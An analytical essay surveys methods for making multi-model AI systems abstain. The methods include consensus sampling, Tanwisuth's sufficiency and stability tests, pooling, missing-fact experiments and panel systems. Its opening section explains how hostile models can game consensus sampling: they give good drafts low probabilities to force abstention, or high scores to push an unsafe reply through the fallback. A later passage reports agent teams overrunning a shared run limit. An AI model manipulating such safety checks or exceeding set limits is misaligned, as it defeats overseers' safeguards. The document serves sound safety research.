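A version that never abstains first appeared in December 2025. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and that unsafe models can make it abstain more often by giving good drafts very low probabilities. Their Reliable Consensus Sampling runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected drafts. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s drafts that had the highest chances of acceptance. It then adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to each one and releases the draft with the highest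 total. Low probabilities from unsafe models therefore no longer count against a draft at this step.

However, high scores from a hostile model do count. Suppose the bank's chatbot drafts C four times and A once, and all five rounds fail. The shortlist is then A and C. With three models and s = 2, only each draft's largest probability counts, 0.6 for A and 0.9 for C, so the system sends C. Across all the ways that five rounds can fail, the chance of sending C rises from zero to at least 1%.

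The limit on risk gains a second term, (1 − Z)^R × ρ, where ρ is the chance that the fallback releases something unsafe. Cui and colleagues argue that this term becomes negligible with enough rounds, but it is large when overlap is low, which is also when ordinary consensus sampling abstains most. In their tests with a minority of unsafe models, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time, so the fallback must have supplied most of the new method's answers.

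Those tests used probabilities from three Qwen models on harmful requests, and simulated the unsafe models by altering them. The share of answers that came from unsafe models follows from the published rates:

| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| A minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 83% | 17% | 0% |
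| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Colluding | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 68% | 32% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in safety, but their "safe rate", the first column of percentages, counts every abstention as a failure. The new method roughly doubled the share of prompts answered by an unsafe model in both settings. But unsafe models supplied a smaller fraction of the answers it gave. When they were a minority, that fraction fell from 28% to 17%.

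Neither figure measures harm directly, because the tests recorded which model wrote an answer, not what the answer contained. If model 3 in the bank example drafted reply A, the tests would count the reply as unsafe, even though models 1 and 2 both give A a probability of at least 0.5. Consensus sampling's guarantee is about the content of outputs, so these tests don't show whether the guarantee held.

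When a minority of the models are unsafe, the fallback adds about 62 answers from safe models and 9 from unsafe ones per 100 prompts. If all 9 were harmful, the fallback would be worth using only if the harm from one harmful answer were less than about seven times the benefit of one useful answer. A planted security flaw in a bank's software would probably do far more harm than that.

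## Discarded information and unresolved arbitration as separate grounds for abstaining

The rules described so far treat conflict as a single quantity, but a bank whose experts disagree could have two different reasons to hold a payment. The summary of their scores may have dropped information that would change the decision, or nobody may have decided how much weight to give each expert.

Tanwisuth's draft theory of July 2025 has separate tests for discarded information and unresolved arbitration. The agent passes the sufficiency test if everything the summary merges would have led to nearly the same decision, and the stability test if every acceptable weighting of the experts leads to nearly the same decision. It acts only if it passes both. The distinction is useful, but the draft contains arithmetic errors, and one of its procedures makes the stability test impossible to fail.

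### Strategic equivalence

The sufficiency test adapts an idea from game theory. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked how much an agent needs to know about the others it works with. A driver needs to know which side of the road other cars keep to, but not where they are going or whether they have manual gearboxes. Lauffer and colleagues call two policies (ways the other players might behave) strategically equivalent if exactly the same responses are best against both.

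In their small example, one player picks A or B and the other picks C, D or E. Both get 1 if A is paired with C or E, or if B is paired with D, and otherwise both get 0. Suppose the second player picks D 40% of the time. Then A scores an average of 0.6 and B scores 0.4, however the other 60% is divided between C and E. The first player only needs to know whether the chance of D is below, above or exactly one half, so the second player's infinitely many policies reduce to three classes. Lauffer and colleagues proved that such classes are the coarsest grouping that still lets a player be sure which responses are best.

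These classes ignore how good the best response is. A yields 1 if the second player never picks D and only 0.51 if the second player picks D 49% of the time, yet both of those policies are in the same class. Lauffer and colleagues also define a finer, "valued" version that separates policies with different payoffs.

Tanwisuth applies the version without payoffs inside a single agent, with the experts' scores replacing the other players' policies. A score profile is a complete table of every expert's score for every action. Two profiles are equivalent if the agent would behave the same way on both.

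### From scores to divergences

A best response is all or nothing, since an action scored 0.51 beats one scored 0.50 just as surely as 1 beats 0. Tanwisuth and Goodman (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Strategic Representations*, replaced it with a softer rule, which the July draft also uses. Expert k gives action a the score Q_k(a), between 0 and 1, and has weight W_k, where the weights add up to 1. The agent averages the scores and picks each action with a probability given by the softmax function:

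π(a) = exp(Q̄(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q̄(b)/τ), where Q̄(a) = Σ_k W_k Q_k(a)

The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how random the choice is. With two actions, approve and block, the chance of approving at a given temperature depends only on the lead, which is the average score for approving minus the average score for blocking. At a temperature of 0.2, that chance is 99.3% for a lead of 1, 73% for a lead of 0.2, and 50% for a lead of zero.

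Both tests compare policies by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity that Jensen-Shannon disagreement averages over an ensemble's members:

KL(π‖π′) = Σ_a π(a) ln [π(a)/π′(a)]

It is zero when the policies are identical. The tests use the largest value they can find:

- The sufficiency divergence is the largest KL between the policies for any two score profiles that have the same summary.
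- The stability divergence is the largest KL between the policies for any two acceptable weightings of the actual scores.

The agent acts only if both are below a threshold ε, which is 0.01 in the draft's example. By Pinsker's inequality, two probabilities for the same action can differ by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is about 7 percentage points at this threshold.

### A summary that drops too much

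Suppose three experts score a payment, the bank weights them equally, and only the label "most experts favour approving" reaches the decision. Many score profiles fit that label, including these two. Scores are listed with approve first and block second, and the temperature is 0.2.

| Experts' scores | Average | Chance of approving |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.99 |
| (0.6, 0.5), (0.6, 0.5), (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.67) | 0.21 |

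In the second profile, two experts slightly prefer approving and one strongly prefers blocking. The label records the majority but not the strength of the objection. The divergence between the two policies is 1.52 nats in one direction and 3.45 in the other. The sufficiency divergence is therefore at least 3.45 nats, far above 0.01, so the agent abstains.

The agent would abstain even if all three experts had given (1, 0), because the test covers every profile that fits the label. "Most experts favour blocking" fails the test for the same reason, so an agent that relied on majority labels would never act. The sufficiency test is therefore more useful for checking the design of a summary than for checking individual payments.

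Tanwisuth proves that the coarsest summary with zero divergence merges all profiles that have the same policy and no others. With two actions and equal weights, this summary is a single number, the lead. If the threshold is 0.01, the bank can round the lead to roughly 20 levels, narrow near zero and wider near the ends, and still pass. With many actions, finding the ideal summary may take too much computation. Tanwisuth suggests searching a limited family of summaries for the most compressed one that stays within the threshold.

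### Experts that nobody has ranked

Now suppose there are two experts, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the system keeps all four scores. The summary merges nothing, so the sufficiency divergence is zero. But the chance of approving is 0.99 if the bank trusts only the expert at (1, 0), 0.01 if it trusts only the other, and 0.5 if it weights them equally. If all these weightings are acceptable, the stability divergence is 4.93 and the agent abstains.

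The system already has all the scores but lacks a decision about how much each expert should count, so more detail about the scores wouldn't help.

That decision would have to be quite precise, because these two experts pass at a threshold of 0.01 only if the acceptable weights for the expert at (1, 0) lie between about 48.6% and 51.4%. The test is easy to run with only two actions, because the system just finds the acceptable weightings with the highest and lowest lead and compares their policies.

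### Ngo's well-foundedness

Tanwisuth calls a decision "well-founded" if it passes both tests. The term comes from Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who advised on the draft. Ngo uses it for agents in which a conflict between the parts doesn't spread into the parts. For example, a country that splits into a hostile east and west is incoherent, but each half still works, and the two can separate or sign a treaty. If the factions instead live on the same streets, the conflict is inside every town.

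Ngo has not yet defined well-foundedness precisely, but distinguishes it from coherence, the degree to which disagreeing parts can still act as one agent. Tanwisuth's tests seem closer to coherence, because they measure whether conflict among the experts changes what the agent does. Each expert in the draft is also just a list of scores, so it has no inner parts for a conflict to spread into.

### Correcting the draft's example

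Tanwisuth illustrates both tests with three experts, three actions and a temperature of 0.2. In one profile, all the experts give the scores (1, 0, 0). In the other, the second expert gives (1, 0.1, 0) and the other experts' scores are unchanged. According to the draft, this small change makes both tests fail, but its softmax calculation is wrong. For scores of (1, 0, 0), the probability of the first action is e⁵/(e⁵ + 2), or 0.987, rather than the 0.88 given in the draft.

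| Quantity | Draft | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first action, all experts at (1, 0, 0) | 0.88 | 0.987 |
| Same, after the second expert's change | 0.82 | 0.986 |
| Same, trusting only the second expert | 0.78 | 0.982 |
| Divergence reported for sufficiency | 0.019 | 0.0001 |
| Divergence reported for stability | 0.041 | 0.001 |

Both corrected divergences are below the threshold of 0.01, so the agent would act. The second expert's change raises the chance of the second action from 0.66% to 0.78%, rather than doubling it as the draft says. For the stability test to fail, the second expert's score for that action would have to be about 0.23 instead of 0.1.

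The example has another problem that correcting the arithmetic doesn't fix. It uses the average as the summary, and the two profiles have different averages, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.033, 0). The sufficiency test compares only profiles with the same summary, so it doesn't apply to these two. The average also reflects the second expert's change, as it should. This problem doesn't affect the definitions, but it leaves the draft without a worked case in which either test fails.

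The draft's advice on sampling is also too optimistic. An agent usually can't check every profile or weighting, so Tanwisuth proposes sampling pairs and taking the largest divergence found. The draft recommends 100 to 1,000 samples for at least 99% confidence, and gives a formula for how far the sampled maximum may fall short of the true one. For two actions at a temperature of 0.2, the formula gives 97% confidence under the most favourable settings in the recommended range that the shortfall is at most 0.25, which is 25 times the threshold of 0.01. A shortfall of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence would take about 750,000 samples.

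### An average can pass automatically

Suppose the agent's policy depends only on the equally weighted average, and its summary is that same average. Any two profiles with the same summary then have the same policy, so the sufficiency divergence is zero however much the experts disagree. It is zero when all three experts are at (0.5, 0.5), and also when they are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), even though the average doesn't show the sharp conflict between the first two.

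This is consistent with the definition, because a summary only has to keep what the agent's existing policy uses to pass the sufficiency test. If the policy doesn't use information about disagreement, losing that information counts as harmless. The test doesn't cover whether the policy should use it.

The average can fail if the policy weights the experts unequally. Suppose the first expert gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each. With scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the chance of approving is 97%. If the first two experts swap scores, the chance falls to 3%. The plain average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases because it no longer shows which expert gave which score.

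The two tests therefore depend on each other more than it appears from the draft. A plain average is sufficient if equal weighting is settled, but not if the 80% weighting is also acceptable. An agent that has stored only the average can't run the stability test, which requires each expert's scores. A stricter sufficiency test could require the summary to preserve the policy under every acceptable weighting, and the average in this example would fail it.

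### Acting at random to pass

The temperature alone can decide the result of the stability test. This table compares two pairs of experts, where either expert in a pair can receive all the weight. Each cell gives the chance of approving when the bank trusts only the first expert, the chance when it trusts only the second, and the stability divergence.

| Temperature | Experts at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0) | Experts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
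|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Above 0.9999 for both; 0.00004 | Almost 1 and almost 0; 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 and 0.953; 0.053 | 0.993 and 0.007; 4.93 |
| 2 | 0.62 and 0.57; 0.005 | 0.62 and 0.38; 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.525 and 0.515; 0.0002 | 0.525 and 0.475; 0.005 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the agent abstains even when both experts clearly favour approving, because one favours it more strongly. At a temperature of 10, even completely opposed experts pass the test. They still disagree, but the agent acts almost at random whichever expert it trusts, so the weights hardly matter.

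Tanwisuth expects a lower temperature to make the agent abstain more often. That holds for the opposed pair, but the pair that agrees fails at 0.2 and passes at 0.05. The draft also says that more score profiles become exactly equivalent as the temperature rises. The earlier proof by Tanwisuth and Goodman contradicts this. It shows that two softmax policies at the same temperature are identical only if their scores differ by a constant, whatever that temperature is. Raising the temperature brings different policies closer together but does not make them identical.

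The divergence can also be small when the preferred action changes. At a temperature of 0.2, leads of 0.02 and −0.02 have a divergence of 0.005, so they pass, even though one favours approving and the other favours blocking. Tanwisuth and Goodman acknowledge that softmax can mask such differences near a tie. This is arguably harmless, because the experts score the two actions almost equally.

Ignoring payoffs is a more serious omission. Average scores of (0.95, 0.45) and (0.5, 0) both have a lead of 0.5, so they give the same policy and count as equivalent. But if the scores measure safety, the best action is very safe in the first case and only moderately safe in the second, and a bank might well want to hold the second payment. Lauffer and colleagues' valued version of strategic equivalence would distinguish the two cases.

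### Who decides which weightings are acceptable

The result of the stability test depends heavily on the set of acceptable weightings. If the set contains only one weighting, the test always passes. If it contains every possible weighting, the test passes only if each expert, when trusted alone, leads to nearly the same policy, which is close to a unanimity rule.

Tanwisuth offers three ways to build the set:

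- Give more weight to experts with higher competence scores, based for example on past accuracy. An expert's weight is proportional to exp(α × competence), for every α from zero up to some maximum.
- Give more weight to experts whose predictions have a lower variance.
- Allow every weighting within some fixed distance of equal weights.

Each method has a limit, and the draft doesn't specify how to choose it. Suppose the experts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have competence scores of 0.9 and 0.6. If the maximum α is 3, the weight of the more competent expert can range from 50% to 71%. The chance of approving then ranges from 50% to 89%, the stability divergence is 0.48, and the agent abstains. If the maximum is 0.3, with the same experts, scores and payment, the weight only goes up to 52% and the chance of approving to 56%. The divergence is then 0.006, so the agent acts.

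The competence method also fits poorly with the rest of the theory. Measuring past accuracy requires feedback on which experts were right, and Tanwisuth's agent gets none. The method could use records from elsewhere, but accuracy means little for an expert whose scores express a priority such as safety. The variance method has a similar problem, because the draft doesn't explain what the variance of a fixed score would be.

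Other methods use data to narrow the set, as Sawarni and colleagues do with records of past patients' outcomes. But when experts pursue different goals, such records cannot show how much each goal should count.

Tanwisuth's Algorithm 2 goes wrong in a different way. It is meant to build the set of acceptable weightings automatically:

1. Start with equal weights only.
2. Generate the candidate weightings from one of the three methods.
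3. Add them if the stability divergence of the enlarged set stays below the threshold. Otherwise leave them all out.
4. Repeat for the other two methods and return the result.

Any set this algorithm returns has already passed the stability test, so it can't fail when the test is run again. If the candidates for the two opposed experts are all weights between 40% and 60%, the chance of approving ranges from 27% to 73%, a divergence of 0.46, so the algorithm leaves them out. If the other two methods also produce too much divergence, only equal weights remain. Because the algorithm has removed the weightings that would reveal the disagreement, the agent passes the test with a divergence of zero and approves or blocks with equal probability, when it should have abstained.

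The same example contradicts the draft's claim that this algorithm returns the largest stable set. Weights between 49% and 51% would have kept the divergence at 0.005, but the algorithm can only accept or reject all of a method's candidates together. Elsewhere in the draft, Tanwisuth recommends combining the weightings from all three methods. Testing that combined set, and abstaining if it fails, avoids the circularity.

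The range of scores each expert uses also settles part of the arbitration before anyone discusses weights. Suppose one expert scores approving at 0.4 and blocking at 0.6, while the other scores them at 1 and 0. With equal weights, approving leads by 0.4 and has an 88% chance of being chosen. If the first expert used the full range and gave 0 and 1, that chance would be 50%. Stretching an expert's scores has much the same effect as giving it more weight, so a bank that settles on equal weights hasn't necessarily given the experts equal influence.

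One objection to the whole approach is that an agent unsure about the weights should assign them probabilities, average over them, and decide as usual with the resulting weighting. But someone would have to choose those probabilities, and if the experts represent different goals, that choice is as contested as the weights were. The objection does point to a gap in Tanwisuth's tests. Unlike Chow's rule, they ignore what is lost by abstaining, so they can require an agent to abstain when either action would have been better than the default.

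### When a compromise leaves an expert worse off

If the bank does settle the weights, the stability test passes, but the compromise may still be worse for one or both experts than getting their own way. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) studies when every member of a group can gain from combining.

They treat each member as a probability distribution over outcomes and combine the members in a logarithmic pool. For each outcome, the pool raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products to add up to 1. Tanwisuth's weighted policy is such a pool, because the exponential of a weighted sum of scores is a product of exponentials. Averaging the experts' scores with these weights and then applying softmax therefore gives the same result as pooling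 the policies each expert would follow alone.

Lee and colleagues measure a member's benefit by the logarithm of the probabilities it assigns. They take its average over outcomes drawn from the pool and subtract its average over outcomes drawn from the member's own distribution. A member gains if the pool favours outcomes that the member itself rated as likely. With two outcomes, if member i gives the first a probability of x_i and the pool gives it x, this simplifies to

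benefit = (x − x_i) ln [x_i/(1 − x_i)]

They proved that when two members with different probabilities combine over two outcomes, one can't gain without the other losing, whatever positive weights are used. The pool's probability always lies strictly between theirs. With equal weights and approval probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives 0.79. The member at 0.6 gains 0.08, because the pool gives a higher probability to the outcome that member prefers, and the member at 0.9 loses 0.25. If the members are on opposite sides of one half, both lose. The opposed experts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each lose 2.47 when the pool gives 0.5.

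The theorem covers two members, but the argument extends to more. The pool still lies strictly between the highest and lowest probabilities. If the highest is above one half, the member that gave it loses. Otherwise, the lowest is below one half, and the member that gave it loses.

With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose the bank can also phone the customer, and both experts give that a probability of 0.8. One gives approving 0.19 and blocking 0.01, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the pool gives phoning 0.90 and the other two actions 0.05 each, and both experts gain about 0.03. The pool strengthens the option they agree on and weakens the two they disagree on. But Lee and colleagues also proved that some groups can't all gain under any weights. If the system averages the probabilities directly instead of using a logarithmic pool, members with different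 distributions can never all gain, however many outcomes there are.

For the bank, the theorem means that no choice of weights for an approve-or-block decision can satisfy every expert by this measure. Holding the payment may satisfy them even less, so the theorem alone doesn't justify abstaining. The measure also makes more sense for experts that prefer particular outcomes than for experts that estimate facts. A model that estimates the chance of fraud at 0.6 gets no real benefit from a pooled estimate of 0.8.

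### What has been tested

Lauffer and colleagues computed strategic equivalence for tasks in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and found their algorithms much more efficient than the alternatives tested. Those experiments concern what one player needs to know about another, and involve no abstention. Tanwisuth's July draft asserts that acting before internal conflicts are resolved often performs worse than waiting, but it reports no experiments or measurements.

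Tanwisuth and Leja propose a simpler approach in a later workshop paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions*. The system would record how far the best action beats the alternatives and abstain when this margin is small. This rule would catch a case that both of the July tests miss. Two experts at (0.5, 0.5) agree completely, so every weighting gives the same policy, but that policy chooses between the two actions at random.

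However, a margin doesn't replace the stability test. If the opposed experts have weights of 80% and 20%, approving leads by 0.6 and the agent would act, even if the reverse weighting were just as acceptable. The workshop paper, a position paper, leaves open how to compute margins when there are many actions, how to learn them without knowing the true rewards, and where to set the threshold when people disagree about how bad errors and abstentions are.

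Experiments on the full theory appear only as plans, in Tanwisuth's funding proposal, *Alignment as epistemic system governance under compression*. Tanwisuth intended to use simple one-step choice problems with several experts, Overcooked with varied partners, and small communication tasks for agents built on language models. Each experiment would check whether the two tests prevent serious coordination failures without reducing overall performance. Tanwisuth states that failures of sufficiency and of stability "appear independently in practice", but gives no data. The proposal raised no money on the funding site Manifund.

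Tanwisuth names excessive abstention as one likely way for the project to fail, and the experts at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0) show how that could happen. Both clearly favour approving the payment, yet with the draft's temperature and threshold, an agent that accepted either expert's judgement alone would hold the payment.

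## Telling the two grounds apart in practice, and the remedy each calls for

How to resolve a held payment depends on why the system abstained. If a delivery address is missing, the bank can ask the shop for it. If averaging hid a password change, the analyst can look it up. Neither step helps when nobody has settled how much each member should count, and someone with authority over the bank's policy then has to decide.

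Mixing up the remedies causes harm. When a bank's safety and service experts disagree about an honest customer's payment, repeatedly asking the customer for documents delays the payment without resolving the disagreement. The bank may also release a fraudulent payment if it decides how much weight to give each expert while it still lacks the address that would have exposed the fraud.

### When the deciding fact is missing

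Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested whether extra reasoning can make up for a missing fact. In each task, the agent gets a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to one shared setting, and it has to name the version now in force. The last event is one of three operations, each leaving a different version in force. Heng ran every task twice, once with the last event visible and once with it blanked out. When it is blank, the prompt is the same whichever operation took place, so a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right.

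With the event visible, the model (gpt-6-sol) solved all 40 tasks under every method. With the event hidden, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier working together | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote of five samples | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that cannot reveal the hidden event | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that can read any event | 40 of 40 |
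| One added sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 |

None of the methods that left the event hidden did significantly better than guessing, and Heng also proved that no such method can guarantee better results. The three possible situations produce the same prompt, so the probability that the model gives a particular answer is the same in all three. Each situation has a different right answer, and the probabilities of these three answers add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of a third or less. One yes-or-no hint could raise the guaranteed success rate to at most a half, and guaranteeing the right answer every time takes two hints.

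The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden. Heng's tasks required an answer, but at that confidence a system following Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2 would have abstained, though it could not have determined from the confidence alone that it should read the log.

A companion study repeated the test on 80 new tasks with two Anthropic models. Both solved all 80 when told the current version. Without that information, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13 to 21 and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 0 to 6, both below the roughly 27 expected from guessing. Haiku usually named the version in force before the hidden event, which was always wrong in these tasks. Repeated samples from a model with that habit would mostly agree, so a missing fact doesn't always show up as disagreement.

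Heng withheld the event from the agent. Combining members lost no facts, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an average or a vote hides a decisive one. The reasoning still applies, because a system that decides from a summary has no other information. Heng proved that a checker with only a summary can judge every proposed action correctly only if the summary never merges situations that allow different actions. Suppose a team may run 20 commands and the checker records only whether any runs are left. It can't distinguish ten left from one left, although a request for five more is acceptable only when ten are left.

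The sufficiency test requires nearly the same decision in every merged case. Heng's condition for acting is looser, requiring only one action that is acceptable in all of them. If phoning the customer is acceptable whether the three members are all unsure or sharply split, the bank can phone without recovering their scores.

A fact that the summary dropped is still in the members' inputs or outputs, so it may be easy to recover, but a fact that no member ever received requires a new observation.

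### Finding out what to fetch

Fetching every field takes a lot of resources, so Heng gives a procedure for choosing which ones to fetch. The system searches for two situations that match in every field it can see but allow different actions. It adds whichever field separates them using the fewest resources, and repeats the search until it finds no such pair. It then drops any field it doesn't need.

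Heng tested this on 200 simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed along the way. One new rule required special approval for hazardous materials. A system that kept its original fields and rules accepted 3,961 invalid purchases. A system that adopted the new rules but kept the old fields accepted no invalid purchases, but it blocked 2,618 valid ones because it lacked the fields needed to check the new requirements. The procedure made neither kind of error, at 28% of the cost of showing every field.

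In 50 of the projects, a spending freeze took effect that no available field recorded. The procedure reported "unresolved" in those cases, which correctly signals the need for a new source of information. These simulations were small enough for a program to check every possible situation, which a bank can't do. Even a complete search won't find a variable that nobody thought to include in the model.

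### Choosing the check that separates rival answers

A disagreement can show which fact is worth looking up. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model attempts an office task ten times and then checks the attempts against the source files. The system's disagreement resolver finds a claim on which the attempts differ and looks for the check that best distinguishes between the rival answers.

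In the paper's worked example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million, from the final report. The resolver looks up the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and keeps 120 million, whereas a majority vote would have kept 100 million.

The resolver prefers checks with a high expected information gain, which is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the check. Suppose a bank considers fraud and a legitimate payment equally likely, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. If a phone call to the customer gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the payment is fraudulent, the average entropy falls to 0.199 nats, a gain of about 0.49. Checking the type of shop, which gives the right answer 60% of the time, gains only 0.02 nats. The resolver relies on the model's judgment of which check looks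 most informative rather than calculating these numbers.

Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each task in a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work. When the attempts disagreed on a claim, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. So in roughly a quarter of disputes, a good check could recover a right answer that a vote would discard. Across five benchmarks, the same model averaged 49.6 with a single attempt, 50.4 with majority voting and 54.3 with the resolver. The full system, which also checks claims that all the attempts share, averaged 56.1.

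Much of that gain seems to come from opening the files. A simpler checker, which had the same tools and could also revise the chosen attempt but followed no set procedure, scored 53.1. The resolver scored 1.2 points higher than this checker and 4.7 points higher than a single attempt.

If the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the system marks it as unresolved and presents both readings where the format allows. This works for a report, which can go out with one figure in doubt, but not for a payment, which a bank must either release or hold.

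### When everyone has the same information

Another of Heng's experiments shows a failure that information did not fix. Three agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, shared a limit of 20 command runs. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five trials. When Heng showed them the running total, they still exceeded it in four of five. They never exceeded it when software blocked the 21st run, or when the executor had a fixed quota of 14 runs and the verifier had 6.

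Five trials per method is a small sample, and agents using too many runs isn't the same as experts scoring one action differently. But the agents already had the total number of runs allowed. They lacked a binding rule for dividing those runs among themselves, and the quotas supplied one.

Medical specialists can likewise read the same notes and disagree about what they show. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) introduces a panel called CAMP for such cases. A language model in the role of attending physician first accepts or rejects each candidate diagnosis, then chooses three specialists to suit the patient. The same model plays all three. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or stays neutral if the evidence is insufficient or the question is outside its field. It also gives a quotation and a reason.

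If two specialists vote to keep and one is neutral, the decision is to keep. One vote to keep and two neutral votes suggest that the panel lacks the expertise, so the system uses the attending agent's first judgement. If at least one specialist votes to keep and another votes to refuse, the attending agent reads their reasons and decides.

In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no fever or abscess. The third voted to keep it because of local redness and swelling. The attending agent sided with the third, reasoning that fever and abscess are late complications, so their absence is only weak evidence against an early case. All three specialists had the same notes but disagreed about how much weight to give the missing signs.

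Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 hospital cases. The scores below are macro F1, which is higher when the system accepts more of the right diagnoses and fewer wrong ones.

| Language model | Single agent | Best rival method | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 76.5 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | Not tested | 91.3 |

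Lu and colleagues write that CAMP is in the top two on every model, but it came third on Gemma-3-27B in their results. On Llama-3.1-70B, CAMP beat the next-best method, a plain majority vote, by only 1.7 points. The scores are also for the whole system, so they don't separate the effect of weighing reasons from the effects of choosing specialists or allowing neutral votes.

In conflicts over priorities, CAMP's attending agent weighs the arguments afresh in each case and never states a general weighting, so two similar patients could get different treatment. A bank whose experts disagree about safety and service would want a written rule. When most specialists are neutral, which indicates a lack of expertise, CAMP could call in another specialist. Instead, it falls back on a judgement made before the panel met, and it never abstains on a diagnosis.

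### Systems that name their reason for abstaining

A system that reports why it abstained could send each case to the right remedy automatically. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, attempt this with aspect-based causal abstention. Two agents agree on several aspects from which to approach a question. For "Who invented the light bulb?", the aspects include official filings and patent disputes. The language model then reasons from each aspect several times, and the method estimates how much to trust the answers.

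The method turns the answers into vectors and compares them with their weighted average. If the vectors point in very different directions, the system abstains and reports conflict. If the average is close to the vectors for phrases such as "I don't know", it abstains and reports insufficient knowledge. Otherwise it combines the answers.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the system's labels on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset that includes claims with conflicting evidence and claims with too little. When the system rightly abstained, it labelled 14.3% of the conflict cases as insufficiency and 18.7% of the insufficiency cases as conflict. In a bank, staff would respond to the first error by looking for documents they already had. After the second, a manager would have to choose between positions that both lacked support.

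Those rates exclude claims on which the system should have abstained but didn't. With GPT-4.1, it abstained on only 38.5% of the claims where it should have. If labelling errors were about as common with that model, the system abstained and gave the right reason on only about a third of the claims that warranted abstention.

Correctly identifying a conflict doesn't determine the remedy. When asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, a model may name Quasimodo if it reasons about fiction and real people if it reasons about history. These answers conflict, but the missing information is which one the user means, so the system can ask instead of weighing them.

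Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint*, proposes an architecture in which every halt carries a record of its cause. The agent reads each input through several frames, such as a fraud frame and a customer-service frame. The residual is the part of the input that the active frames can't represent. The agent can halt in three ways:

| Halt | Example | Remedy |
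|---|---|---|
| The residual stays too high | A contract in an unfamiliar field of law | Learn or acquire what is missing |
| The agent runs out of attempts | The fraud frame favours declining a payment and the service frame favours approving it | Reconcile the two |
| A rule forbids the action | A request that the agent's values rule out | Neither, since the refusal stands |

The second type of halt is ambiguous. The agent can also run out of attempts while still extending its frames to cover an unfamiliar input, and then the cause is a gap in what it can represent. The system therefore can't choose a remedy from the halt's type alone and has to consult the recorded cause.

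The residual can also miss absent evidence. It measures the part of the input that fits no frame, and a document that never arrived adds nothing to the input. Amornbunchornvej treats a missing document as a high-residual case, but under the formula this works only if something in the input shows that the document is missing. The paper proves that the agent always stops with exactly one recorded cause. It reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often that cause would be the right one.

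Some systems calculate the information needed to tell the grounds apart and then discard it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims by splitting each into conditions and comparing every condition with the available evidence. A language model scores how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts the condition. The system then takes the difference between the highest support score and the highest contradiction score. Its confidence in the whole claim is the largest such difference, ignoring the sign, among the essential conditions.

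Suppose a claim has one essential condition and no sentence addresses it, so the highest scores are 0.03 for support and 0.02 for contradiction, and the confidence is 0.01. If one study strongly supports the condition and another strongly contradicts it, the scores might be 0.96 and 0.95, and the confidence is again 0.01. The system abstains both times, apparently for the same reason. Reporting the two scores separately would show whether to look for more studies or compare the ones it has, much as vacuity and dissonance do for evidential networks.

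### Conflicts that no evidence settles

Some disputes have no single right answer, even for a perfectly informed member. In *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga discuss three overlapping treaties that govern genetic material from the sea. In places, the treaties leave open which obligations apply. Nanda and colleagues argue that this is a property of the law, so better training data would not remove it. They call for "formal irresolution", in which the system states that the law does not decide the question.

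They propose three kinds of output and illustrate them with one scenario. In it, a research group collects samples in a country's waters and on the high seas, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge, and a company later develops a product from the published data.

- One treaty clearly requires the parties to give notice before collection, so the system can answer that part outright.
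- The treaties leave unresolved how benefits from the traditional knowledge should be shared when the material comes from the high seas. The system presents the competing obligations and says that the point is contested.
- The system may have missed relevant provisions, so it also warns that its list may be incomplete.

The warning about completeness matters more than its place in the list suggests. In an earlier test on 15 legal questions, the best of four language models found only 53% of the relevant provisions. A third provision may settle which of two conflicting provisions takes priority, so a system that finds only about half of the relevant law is poorly placed to declare it contested. Nanda and colleagues suggest following cross-references between treaty articles to detect gaps, but they haven't tested this or the three outputs.

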